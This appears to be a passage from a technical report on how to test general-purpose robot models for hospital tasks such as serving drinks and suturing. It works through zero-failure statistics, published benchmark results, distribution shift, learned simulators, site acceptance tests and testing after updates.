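Published tests rarely measure harm. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), benchmarks for general-purpose robot models focus on how well the models perform in unfamiliar conditions rather than on repeatability, speed or safety.

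### What a clean record can show

Suppose the robot has delivered $n$ drinks and harmed nobody. If the true harm rate is $h$ in every trial, and no trial affects another, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-h)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $h$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

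Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 300 harms in 100,000 drinks.

To claim fewer than one harm in 100,000 drinks, the maker therefore needs about 300,000 deliveries without harm. At 100 drinks per robot per day, that is 3,000 robot-days, or ten robots working for 300 days. If the maker releases a new version of the model every three months, it would need about 34 robots to finish testing each version before the next release.

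If one patient comes to harm during the test, the maker needs more deliveries. Let $\lambda = nh$ be the expected number of harms. The upper limit is now the value at which one harm or none would have a 5 per cent chance:

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 4.74$$

After one harm, the maker needs about 474,000 deliveries, and after two, about 630,000. It should also decide before the test how it will respond to a harm. If it keeps testing until the figures look good again, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

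Even at a rate of one harm per 100,000 drinks served, a fleet of 100 robots, each serving 100 drinks a day, would harm somebody about every ten days.

Real-robot tests are much smaller than this because, as *X2Real* (2026) notes, they are limited by the number of available robots and test environments. Robots in daily use accumulate trials faster. The delivery robots at Children's Hospital Los Angeles have made more than 40,000 trips. If they had hurt no one, which the company does not claim, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about one in 13,000 trips. That limit would apply to task A, carrying supplies, but not to handling drinks.

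The rule of three also depends on assumptions that can easily fail on a ward. Suppose 3,000 patients receive 100 drinks each. If the risk depends mainly on the patient, because some people cannot swallow safely, the hospital has 3,000 independent trials, not 300,000. With no harms, it can then claim only that fewer than one patient in 1,000 is at risk. The rule also assumes that staff notice every harm. A lung infection may appear days after the drink, and if staff connect only half of such infections with the robot, the maker needs twice as many deliveries to support the same claim.

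### Small errors over many steps

Many care tasks are chains of steps, each of which can fail. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability $p$, failures are independent and it cannot retry, it completes all $k$ steps with probability $p^k$. A robot with a 99 per cent chance of success at each step would complete a 29-step task about 75 per cent of the time ($0.99^{29}$). To complete such tasks 99 per cent of the time, it could fail at most about one step in 2,900.

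If the robot notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.99 per cent and it completes 99.7 per cent of the tasks. The robot can retry a failed grasp on a cup, but it cannot undo spilling water on a patient.

The reliability a robot needs also depends on how many movements it makes in a day. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would need to act as intended 99.99 per cent of the time to average one mistake a day, instead of the 100 in the example from Rachman and colleagues.

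### Counting stitches

The most detailed healthcare results for VLA models come from surgery, and none involves a patient. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot sews one stitch in a silicone pad. The robot picks up a needle, passes it through both sides of a wound, pulls the thread through and ties a knot.

The team trained four models on its demonstrations and gave each ten attempts. Three were general VLA models (π0, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA), and the fourth, ACT, was a much smaller network without general pretraining. ACT completed three stitches without help, and the VLA models completed none.

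The researchers also scored four steps in each attempt, resetting the robot by hand after a failure. ACT, the small model, succeeded in 30 of 40 steps and π0 in 21. That difference just missed the team's threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence that ACT beat π0 is only suggestive. ACT's lead over GR00T N1 and OpenVLA is clear. Haworth and colleagues suggest that a small, uniform set of demonstrations favours a small network. The surgical robot also differs a lot from the robots π0 was trained on.

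More surgical data later changed the ranking. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained a newer general model, GR00T N1.6, on 601 hours of recordings from surgical robots to produce GR00T-H. They fine-tuned GR00T-H on the stitching task and compared it with the original GR00T N1.6, ACT, and LingBot-VA, which builds on a network that predicts video.

GR00T-H completed 5 of 20 stitches, and the three systems compared with it each completed none of 20. None of GR00T-H's attempts failed while it was picking up the needle or passing it between the grippers. Eight failed while it was pushing the needle through the wound, and seven while it was pulling the thread through or tying the knot.

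Twenty attempts per model are too few to establish even the ranking. If GR00T-H and one rival were equally good, a difference at least as large as five successes to none would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Correcting for three comparisons raises that figure to about 14 per cent. The earlier stages also favour GR00T-H, however. After the needle had passed through the wound, 12 of its attempts were still in progress, compared with four, four and one for its rivals.

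ACT's drop from three successes in ten trials to none in twenty also shows that a reliability figure can go out of date. Nelson and colleagues attribute the drop to worn instruments and replaced cameras.

The team then tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing stitching into 29 subtasks and running ten trials of each. The reported success rate of 64 per cent is the average across subtasks, not the share of stitches completed. The robot succeeded in all ten trials of each of three knot-tying subtasks, but in only two of ten trials of one thread-cutting subtask and three of ten of another.

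An average success rate also does not show how likely the robot is to complete every step in a chain. For a given average, that chance is greatest when all the steps are equally reliable. Even then, at 64 per cent per step and with no retries, the robot would complete about one stitch in 400,000. This is not a forecast, because a real robot can repeat some steps, but its strong steps still cannot make up for its weak performance on the two cuts.

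### Surgery in a simulator

Simulated trials are easy to repeat, so *SurgVLA-Bench* could test each of four VLA models 50 times on each of eight tasks. Success rates ranged from 0 to 78 per cent, with no successes in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and task. OpenVLA had the highest average success rate, at 24.5 per cent. The hardest task was to fetch gauze and place it on a bleeding organ. π0 succeeded once in 50 trials, and the other three models never did.

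One result suggests that training a model on several tasks is part of the problem. SmolVLA, the smallest model, never picked up the gauze after such training, but succeeded in 82 per cent of trials when the researchers trained it on that task alone. A hospital that needs one task done well may therefore find a specialised version more reliable, but it would lose the flexibility of a general model.

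### The best results with everyday objects

General-purpose systems do much better at handling blocks, bowls and tools. The highest published figures come from Apple's *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMP1, software that lets a general AI model control a robot arm directly. AMP1 is not a VLA model. In the physical tests, Claude Opus 5.5 examined the camera images, wrote code to move the arm, looked at the result and tried again. It had no demonstrations of the tasks and no ready-made skills such as grasping.

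AMP1 completed 104 of 108 trials (nine on each of twelve tasks). π0.5 completed 30, and FLUX 3 Action, a video-based model like LingBot-VA, completed 49. The comparison favours AMP1 somewhat, because only AMP1 could clear an error in the arm's controller and continue. When such errors also ended AMP1's trials, it completed 94.

For a robot that serves drinks, the details of these trials are less reassuring than the total. In two of the four failures, AMP1 spilled some of the small cubes it was pouring onto a plate, and in the other two a bowl rolled off the table. Most of its difficulties came from collisions with the table, the walls of a bin or the arm itself. A trial still counted as a success if the arm recovered and finished, but at a bedside the collision itself could injure someone. Successful trials took almost five minutes on average, and three quarters of that time was spent waiting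 for the model's reasoning.

In simulation, AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6 per cent of 1,200 trials on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tasks. The best VLA model on the benchmark's public ranking reached 49.2 per cent. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 121 of AMP1's 173 failures to problems with the benchmark, such as scoring software that rejected a correct result. Anyone running trials on a ward would have to check the scoring just as carefully, both for successes marked as failures and for failures marked as successes.

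The team also let AMP1 keep notes and code from practice. This raised its success rate on another simulated benchmark from 26.4 to 84.1 per cent, using the best of five practice runs for each task. The improvement is good for reliability, but a robot that rewrites its notes between drinks no longer has one fixed harm rate. The maker would have to freeze the notes before starting to count trials.

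Google DeepMind announced its most advanced VLA model in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the model can control a whole humanoid, but gives no success rates. A vendor's blog post, eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, cites a DeepMind chart with success rates of 89.6 per cent for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 40 per cent for sealing a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. If these second-hand figures are right, reliability depends heavily on the hand as well as the model.

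The next table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are ranges of true success rates compatible with the published counts. The calculation treats the trials in each row as independent and equally difficult, a generous assumption where a row combines several tasks.

| Test | Source | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stitch in silicone, ACT | Haworth and colleagues | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
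| The same, each of three VLA models | Haworth and colleagues | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Whole stitch in silicone, GR00T-H | Nelson and colleagues | 5 of 20 | 9–49% |
| The same, each of three rivals | Nelson and colleagues | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| Single subtasks on pork, GR00T-H | Nelson and colleagues | 64% of 290 | 58–70% |
| Picking up gauze in simulation, π0.5 | *SurgVLA-Bench* | 39 of 50 | 64–88% |
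| Twelve everyday tasks, AMP1 | Bagherieh and colleagues | 104 of 108 | 91–99% |
| The same, FLUX 3 Action | Bagherieh and colleagues | 49 of 108 | 36–55% |
| The same, π0.5 | Bagherieh and colleagues | 30 of 108 | 20–37% |

Even the best result in the table is consistent with a failure rate as high as 9 per cent. None of the tests measured harm to people, so they cannot support any claim about a harm rate.

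### A stricter way to read a success rate

*ROEP* (Han and Choi, 2026) proposes a protocol that limits what researchers may claim from a success rate. They first check that the model works under normal conditions and that its software settings are right. They then disturb the camera images, repeat each test to see how much the result varies by chance, and record how each failure ended. Finally, they assess whether they have enough evidence to claim anything about recovery from failures.

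The two researchers applied this to three VLA models on eight simulated tasks, with 50 trials per condition. The main disturbance covered part of the image with a black patch and deleted a fifth of the depth measurements. On the four tasks that involved finding and moving particular objects, VLA-Adapter and X-VLA did almost equally well under normal conditions, scoring 92.5 and 98.5 per cent. With the disturbance, VLA-Adapter fell to 17 per cent, while X-VLA fell only to 96 per cent.

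When Han and Choi ran OpenVLA twice on the same object tasks under the same conditions, its success rate differed between runs by an average of 13.5 percentage points, using the larger of two such comparisons for each task. A buyer who compares two robots on 50 trials each could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between the robots.

In one case X-VLA succeeded in every trial, with and without the disturbance, but under the protocol this was still insufficient evidence for any claim about recovery. This rule is sensible for hospitals, because a perfect score in 50 trials doesn't show what will happen when the robot first fails.

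Every failure under the main disturbance was a timeout, and Han and Choi recorded no unsafe attempts. This is weak evidence of safety, because their simulation did not use collisions or dropped objects as a main outcome. Even with perfect detection, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 250 unsafe attempts in 100,000, based on 1,200 disturbed trials. Han and Choi acknowledge that 50 trials per condition cannot give precise estimates of rare safety events.

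### Using what the maker already knows

A maker usually has some evidence about its robot's harm rate before the trials, and a Bayesian estimate lets it use that evidence. The maker first assigns probabilities to different harm rates, then updates them with the trial results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that earlier tests make engineers 90 per cent sure that the harm rate is one in a million. They leave a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw raises it to one in 10,000. After $n$ drinks without harm, the odds of a flaw are

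$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \left(\frac{1-10^{-4}}{1-10^{-6}}\right)^{n}$$

After about 24,000 drink deliveries without harm, the probability of a flaw falls to 1 per cent. That is less than a tenth of the 300,000 deliveries needed without earlier evidence.

The reduction in trials depends on there being only two possibilities. If the true rate is one in 50,000, twice the limit in the safety claim, a robot would get through 24,000 drinks without harming anyone about 62 per cent of the time, and the calculation would wrongly reassure the engineers. The earlier evidence must also come from a similar robot and similar patients. Tests of version 4.1 with healthy volunteers can give the engineers unwarranted confidence about a different version or about patients. A cautious maker would publish its starting assumptions, show how the answer changes under more pessimistic ones, and let someone outside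 the company choose which to use.

### Pooling hospitals

Thirty hospitals with one robot each could complete 300,000 deliveries in 100 days. Pooling their results is the most practical way to reach such numbers, but it assumes that the harm rate is about the same at every hospital.

Each hospital would contribute only 10,000 deliveries. If nobody came to harm, the pooled upper limit would be one in 100,000, but the limit from any single hospital's own data would be about one in 3,300. A hospital that treats many stroke patients might have a true harm rate of one in 10,000 and still have a 37 per cent chance of reporting no harm. Its harm-free results would then help make the pooled figure look safe. The hospitals should report their results separately as well as together, and record differences in patients, cups and staffing.

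Pooling also does not protect the first patients. If every copy of the model has the same flaw, thirty hospitals will expose patients to it thirty times as fast as one. Starting with a few closely watched robots is slower but limits the harm.

### Counting near misses

Near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not, are more frequent than harms, so they seem to offer a quicker way to estimate the risk of harm. Suppose the gripper opens too early in one of every 1,000 drink deliveries. About ten such events would occur in 10,000 deliveries, enough for the maker to measure the rate reasonably well.

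To estimate harms from near misses, however, the maker must know how often an early opening injures someone. If there is one early opening per 1,000 drinks, fewer than one in 100 of them can cause an injury if the total is to stay below one harm in 100,000 drinks. By the rule of three, the maker needs 300 harmless early openings to show this, which takes 300,000 deliveries. Counting near misses does not by itself reduce the number of deliveries needed.

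It saves time only if the second figure comes from elsewhere, such as staged spills with volunteers or hospital records of similar accidents. The people in those sources must resemble the robot's patients, because a spill that only annoys a volunteer may make a frail patient twist and fall. Some near misses may also go uncounted because nobody can see them, as when a patient inhales a little water without coughing and recovers. Near misses are still useful for finding causes, even when they cannot establish a rate.

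### Testing the hard cases

Most drinks on a ward are probably easy, and another easy one adds little information. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients lean forward suddenly as the cup approaches, and that practically all the danger lies in those deliveries. The harm rate for all drinks is then

$$h = 0.01 \times h_{\text{lean}}$$

where $h_{\text{lean}}$ is the harm rate when the patient leans forward. To keep $h$ below one in 100,000, the maker needs to show that $h_{\text{lean}}$ is below one in 1,000. That takes 3,000 harmless staged trials in place of 300,000 ordinary ones, and instrumented dummies can take the patients' place in many of them.

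Of the four methods, this one reduces the number of trials the most without putting patients at risk, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. The maker must know how often the hard case occurs. If 5 per cent of patients lean forward instead of 1 per cent, the same 3,000 trials support a limit of only one harm in 20,000 drinks. The staged movement must also resemble a real one, and the maker needs separate evidence that the other 99 per cent of drinks almost never cause harm.

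Above all, testers must think of the hard cases in advance. Han and Choi's protocol exposed VLA-Adapter's weakness in only 200 trials because the researchers had chosen to cover part of the image. A manufacturer that stages 3,000 sudden movements won't learn how the robot responds to a patient who grips its arm and refuses to let go.

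## Distribution shift: when the ward differs from the test

A failure rate from a test applies only to the mix of patients, rooms and objects in that test. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations developers used to train or test a model and those that arise in use. A robot may fail more often on a ward that differs from its training data. If the ward also differs from the test, people will discover any increase in failures only after the robot starts work there.

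Suppose a maker tests task B, handing a drink to a patient in bed, with alert volunteers in a sunny room. A hospital then uses the robot at night on a ward for older people. The failure rate on the ward may be ten times the rate in the test report, even though every figure in the report is correct.

### Four kinds of shift

The ward may look different from the test setting. Night staff dim the lights, everyone wears yellow gowns during an outbreak, and a bed for very heavy patients has its rails in a different place. The robot should still move the same way, but its camera images are unlike any in the tests.

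Situations that the test covered may also be more common on the ward. For example, the test may have included a few confused patients who reached for the robot's arm. Confusion in older patients often worsens in the evening, so a robot on the night shift will serve many more confused patients.

A change of meaning is harder to spot. Suppose a red lid on a water jug marks a patient who needs help with drinking in one hospital, and a patient who must not drink in the next. More training images from the first hospital can't help, because the lid looks the same in both. Ward slang and local rules about who may ask for a drink can cause the same problem.

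The robot or its model may also change while the ward stays the same. A technician replaces a camera, the gripper's pads wear smooth, or the maker installs new parameters. Even machines of the same type differ. Nelson and colleagues gave each robot configuration its own output layer in GR00T-H, their surgical VLA model, because cable stretch and wear vary from one machine to another.

### The arithmetic of an unrepresentative test

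Let $s$ stand for a kind of situation, $f(s)$ for the robot's failure rate in it, and $p(s)$ for the share of all trials in which it occurs. The overall failure rates in the test and on the ward are then

$$R_{\text{test}} = \sum_s p_{\text{test}}(s)\,f(s), \qquad R_{\text{ward}} = \sum_s p_{\text{ward}}(s)\,f(s)$$

Suppose that confused patients make up 1 per cent of patients in the test and 20 per cent on a night ward. The robot fails with 5 per cent of drinks for confused patients and 0.05 per cent of drinks for other patients. Its failure rate in the test is $0.01 \times 5\% + 0.99 \times 0.05\%$, or about 0.1 per cent. On the ward it is $0.20 \times 5\% + 0.80 \times 0.05\%$, or about 1 per cent. The rate is about ten times higher because the ward has more confused patients, even though the robot performs equally well with each type of patient in both settings.

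A maker who does not know the separate failure rates can still set an upper limit. Let $W$ be the largest ratio of ward frequency to test frequency for any kind of situation. Then

$$R_{\text{ward}} = \sum_s \frac{p_{\text{ward}}(s)}{p_{\text{test}}(s)}\,p_{\text{test}}(s)\,f(s) \;\le\; W \times R_{\text{test}}$$

In the example, $W$ is 20, so the limit is about 2 per cent, twice the true rate. It is pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that every failure in the test involved a confused patient, when only about half did.

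The 300,000 harmless deliveries that support a limit of one harm in 100,000 drinks under the test conditions support a weaker limit of one in 5,000 on a ward where $W$ is 20. Restoring the original limit with the same kind of testing would take six million deliveries. As with patients who lean forward suddenly, it takes much less testing to test confused patients separately and weight the results by the ward's own proportions, which a hospital can find out by counting for a few weeks.

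None of this helps with a situation that the test left out altogether. Its test frequency is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the limit disappears. If such situations make up a share $u$ of ward life, and $W$ now covers only the situations in the test, the most that anyone can say is

$$R_{\text{ward}} \le W \times R_{\text{test}} + u$$

If one drink in 200 involves a situation the tests didn't cover, the failure rate could be half a percentage point higher than the rate measured in the tests. More trials of situations the tests already cover won't reduce that difference.

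The result also depends on how finely the maker sorts situations into categories. The test may have included confused patients, but perhaps none in the dark with a blanket over the cup. If the maker counts that case as "confused patient", $u$ appears to be zero and the calculation looks reassuring. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the failure rate is roughly the same throughout each category.

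### Which changes hurt most

Researchers study the effect of new situations by taking a task that a model does well, changing something in the scene, and counting successes again. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early, large-scale study of this kind. Its software generated 18,604 simulated scenes for four tasks, varying the target objects, surrounding clutter, lighting and camera. The seven models tested did much worse when the lighting or camera changed and when the objects were unfamiliar. Those models date from 2022 to 2024, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

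Most later studies build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks on which many VLA models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that these scores are so high because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different positions.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten models. The benchmark has 10,030 variants, and its official rule forbids training on any of them, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table gives success rates for three of those models and for MCF-Proto, a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that expresses movements relative to the scene instead of a fixed point in the room.

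| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting posture | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Arrangement of objects | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |

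Under unchanged test conditions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time and π0 94.2 per cent. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different posture reduced success the most, and changing the wallpaper reduced it the least. This is a problem for a mobile robot, which parks in a slightly different place at every bed.

A camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8 per cent of trials after camera changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials.

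They also split the rearranged scenes into those with extra objects and those in which the target had moved. Several models coped with extra objects but failed much more often when the target had moved. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness. Once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding, and the arm went to where the object used to be. π0.5 could still succeed up to about 0.4 units.

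These studies changed the scenes in ways the researchers had chosen beforehand. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead used a search program that repeatedly adjusted the scene to make the robot fail. OpenVLA failed in 23.5 per cent of ordinary trials, 56 per cent of trials with objects turned at random, and 83 per cent of trials with the worst rotations the search found. Some of those rotations probably made the object harder for any robot to grasp, so not every failure was a perception error. But knocked-over cups are common on wards, and random testing would have underestimated how often the model could fail.

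*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of this kind, tested seven models under 22 changes, each at three strengths. The changes include faults that a camera cannot show, such as delayed motor commands and wrong readings of the arm's position. The models made 93,800 attempts in total, and their success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent.

Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, leaving the models with an average of a third of their normal success rate. Errors in the gripper's position reading left them with 39 per cent, and delayed commands with 48 per cent. Extra objects on the table did the least harm. For task B, this ranking suggests that a patient's hand in front of the cup, a loose joint sensor or a slow wireless link would reduce success more than a cluttered bedside table.

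Average scores hide large differences between models. One model did barely worse under the strongest motion blur than under the mildest, while π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its normal success rate under mild blur, 36 per cent under medium blur and almost none under strong blur. Ward staff need to know at what level of blur performance starts to drop, which a single score doesn't show.

### Do the models follow the instruction?

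In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction had less effect than most other changes. Fei and colleagues tested whether this was because the models understand language well. On a set of tasks about picking up particular objects, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with one. When they told the models to pick up a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often went for the original object.

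Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings of random letters, and the robot still picked up the salad dressing. When they removed the salad dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. They suspect the models recognise a familiar scene and replay the movement that went with it.

If every training recording from a hospital showed a robot serving the patient by the window, the robot might smoothly serve her even when the nurse named someone else. A test with one patient in the room would not reveal this fault, so the maker has to test with two patients, two cups, and instructions that call for each.

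Wording can still affect how these models perform. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues added a competing instruction to the real one. OpenVLA-OFT, the model that had needed no instruction in the earlier study, dropped to less than 1 per cent of its normal success rate, even with the mildest version. Another model did almost as badly, while the other five kept between 60 and 73 per cent of theirs. Nurses often combine instructions in this way, as in "Give her the water, the juice is for bed five."

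### How the models of 2026 compare

Newer models do better on the older tests. π0 scores about 54 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus when its results are weighted by the number of variants of each kind. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6 per cent for its successor, π0.5. But some new designs are still fragile. The paper's own model resists image noise better than π0.5, yet succeeds in only 9.8 per cent of trials after a camera change.

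*ΔWAM* (2026) claims the highest total, 87.8 per cent, for a model that predicts future camera images as well as movements. The model scores 96.2 per cent with new starting postures, but only 60.9 per cent with moved cameras and 58.4 per cent with rearranged objects. Under the benchmark's usual mix of variants, these scores would allow a total of at most about 83 per cent, even if the model never failed on noisy images. Either the total is based on a different mix or the paper contains an error. A buyer who saw only the total would not notice this discrepancy.

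π0.5 came first on the wider range of faults in LIBERO-MOR, but it still fell from 97 to 63 per cent. GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's general robot model, fell from 95 to 57 per cent. Neither figure predicts performance on a ward, because Chen and colleagues gave all 22 changes equal weight, whereas in a hospital some would occur every hour and others once a year. The study covers only publicly available models, so it leaves out Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.

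All these results come from simulation. For physical robots in medicine, the best comparison is the silicone stitching task on which Nelson and colleagues tested GR00T-H. GR00T-H succeeded in about 73 per cent of attempts at single steps in the usual set-up, and in 54 per cent with a new wound shape and different lighting. Under the same change, the general model from which it came fell from about 37 to 30 per cent, and the small network ACT fell from about 50 to 5 per cent. The paper gives the number of trials per step as 10 in one place and 20 in another, but ACT's drop is too large to be chance with either number.

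### Stating the operating conditions and checking them

The easiest way to handle distribution shift is to forbid use of the robot outside its *operating conditions*, the stated limits of place, people, objects, lighting and instructions within which the safety claim holds. The safety claim for task B already limits the cup, the patient and the hours. The maker might also restrict use to three approved bed models and require a minimum light level at the pillow.

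A condition is useful only if somebody can check it. A technician can measure the light at each bed at 3 am, compare the ward's beds with the approved list, and put a printed target in front of the robot every morning to see whether its cameras have moved. In the perturbation studies, camera angle, starting posture and a clear view of the cup mattered far more than the colour of the curtains, so they deserve the most careful checks.

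Conditions that concern the patient are harder to check. No instrument measures whether someone is too confused to hold a cup, so a nurse has to judge it each time, which takes up some of the time the robot was supposed to save. Software that recognises unfamiliar situations while the robot is working can help, but it makes mistakes.

Hospitals also make changes without telling the robot's maker. A purchasing department that switches to cheaper transparent cups has no reason to think of the robot. The hospital therefore needs a named person who hears about such changes and has the authority to switch the robot off until someone has tested it with the new cups.

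### Varying the test scenes

Within the stated conditions, the maker should vary the scenes deliberately. Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues (2026) did this for two simulated tasks in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*. They changed the lighting, surfaces, visibility and sensor quality, first separately and then together. They kept the scenes plausible by placing stray objects only on surfaces or in containers. Without a safety layer, OpenVLA succeeded in an average of 57.5 per cent of the changed trials.

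A maker can estimate the failure rate by testing on scenes drawn at random, in the proportions in which they occur on the ward. A search for the worst case, like the one in Eva-VLA, finds faults that the maker can then fix, but it cannot estimate the failure rate because it deliberately looks for scenes that cause failures. Liu and colleagues made the models more robust by training them on the scenes from their search. After such training, the maker needs new scenes for the next test, since good results on the old ones may only show that the model has learned those scenes.

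Combinations of changes are a serious problem because dim light, a blanket over the cup and a worn gripper can easily occur together on a real ward. LIBERO-MOR applied one change at a time. Its 22 changes form 231 pairs, and with three strengths for each change there are 2,079 combinations of two. At 200 attempts per combination, the number used in the original study for each single change, each model would need over 400,000 attempts. Nobody could stage that many attempts with physical robots, which explains much of the interest in simulation.

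### Simulated hospitals

*Using Simulation to Build Robotic Systems for Hospital Automation* (NVIDIA, 2026) argues that simulation is indispensable because every hospital has its own layout, equipment, patients and rules, and sending fleets of robots to record them all would cost too much. NVIDIA's Project Rheo lets developers build a simulated operating department, train VLA models there to carry trays or push carts, and vary the surroundings. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sells the computers and software for such simulations, but its argument about cost is sound, and no patient can be hurt during simulated training.

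It is hard to show that success in the simulator predicts success in the hospital. Conventional simulators compute movements from the laws of physics, which works well for trays but badly for soft tissue, bedding and skin. A *learned simulator* is a neural network trained on many recordings to predict what the camera will see after a given movement. The robot's model outputs a movement, the simulator generates the next images, and the robot's model uses those images to select its next movement.

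In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a simulator agrees with a real surgical robot. They trained three VLA models, each to two levels, and tested all six versions on four stitching tasks. Each version made ten real attempts at each task, and the simulator started from the first image of each real attempt. Two people then watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

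The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 with human judges and 0.76 with a trained network as the judge, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a real success rate, so some of the disagreement is probably due to noise in the real results rather than errors in the simulator. For passing the needle between grippers, the correlation with human judges was only 0.47.

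The simulator also overestimated success rates, by an average of 14 percentage points. In some of its videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that was not lined up with it. When Zbinden and colleagues trained the simulator only on successful recordings, the overestimate rose to 32.5 points. A network trained without examples of dropped needles has little basis for predicting them, so makers should record their robots' failures and keep the recordings.

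This level of agreement is good enough to choose between versions of a model. While developing GR00T-H, Nelson and colleagues used the simulator to decide which versions to test on a physical robot. But the agreement is far too imprecise to support a claim about harm, because an error of 14 percentage points is 14,000 times as large as a harm rate of one in 100,000.

The later Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator covers nine types of robot with one network, but the evidence for it is weaker. Nelson and colleagues replayed recorded movements through it and compared the generated images with the real video over 72 frames (about seven seconds). Scenes with real tissue matched less well than scenes on a bench. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not show whether the instruments are in the right place or whether the tissue responds plausibly. They also did not compare success rates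 in the simulator with those on real robots.

Learned simulators also suffer from distribution shift. They are least trustworthy in situations missing from their own recordings, and those situations are often missing from the robot's training data as well. If nobody has recorded a patient gripping the robot's arm, the simulator will still generate a video of it, and the video may be wrong in a way that makes the robot look safe. Simulation can therefore easily produce variations of known situations, but somebody has to find the unknown ones on real wards.

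### Acceptance tests at each hospital

Engineers who install complex machinery usually test it twice, once at the factory and once where the customer will use it. The second test, called a site acceptance test, suits robots well because many distribution shifts are specific to one site. For task B, hospital staff might run 30 handovers with volunteers in real rooms, some during the night shift, using the ward's own cups, beds, lighting and wireless network.

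If something about the ward makes the robot fail in 10 per cent of handovers, 30 trials have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure ($1 - 0.9^{30}$). If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent. An acceptance test of this size is therefore good at catching a gross mismatch, such as a bed rail that blocks the arm, but even 30 perfect handovers cannot replace the maker's much larger trials for rare harm.

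The hospital should choose the test scenes, since the maker's engineers will tend to choose ones they know. Nurses could each suggest the most awkward bed space, the speaker who is hardest to understand and a local expression. The hospital should also agree beforehand on how many failures, and of what kind, would mean sending the robot back. Otherwise, everyone will be tempted to explain away a spill on launch day.

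Acceptance tests reveal a change of meaning better than any benchmark can, because only the staff know, for example, that a red lid means "do not give water" on their ward. Testing the robot with a red-lidded jug takes five minutes. But the tests cannot include frail patients at this stage, so shifts that come from the patients remain largely untested until the hospital begins shadow running or closely supervised use.

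### Testing again after an update

A new version of a model can do better on average but worse in particular situations. LIBERO-Plus tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had been trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together instead of separately. Its ordinary score was slightly higher than the standard version's, at 97.6 per cent, and it coped better with changed lighting. But its success rate was lower with a changed background (83.6 per cent, compared with 92.4) and with a new starting posture (30.6 per cent, compared with 37.2). A hospital that chose this version for its higher ordinary score would have got a robot that performed worse in some of its rooms.

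Makers still need physical trials, even if they check how well the new version predicts recorded movements. Nelson and colleagues found that prediction error is a poor guide to whether a robot completes its task. A small error in one movement changes the next camera image, which changes the next movement, and recordings don't capture this effect.

Repeating 300,000 deliveries for every update is impractical, so the maker needs a fixed set of difficult scenes and should run the old and new versions on each. If the new version passes all of 2,000 scenes that the old one passed, then by the zero-failure bound at most about 0.15 per cent of such scenes have become worse. The maker should repeat each scene several times, because many VLA models start from random numbers and can pass once by luck. It should also add every failure from real wards to the set.

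In the United States, FDA can authorise some updates to medical devices in advance, a power Congress granted in December 2022. The maker of a device may submit a *predetermined change control plan*. Under FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application.

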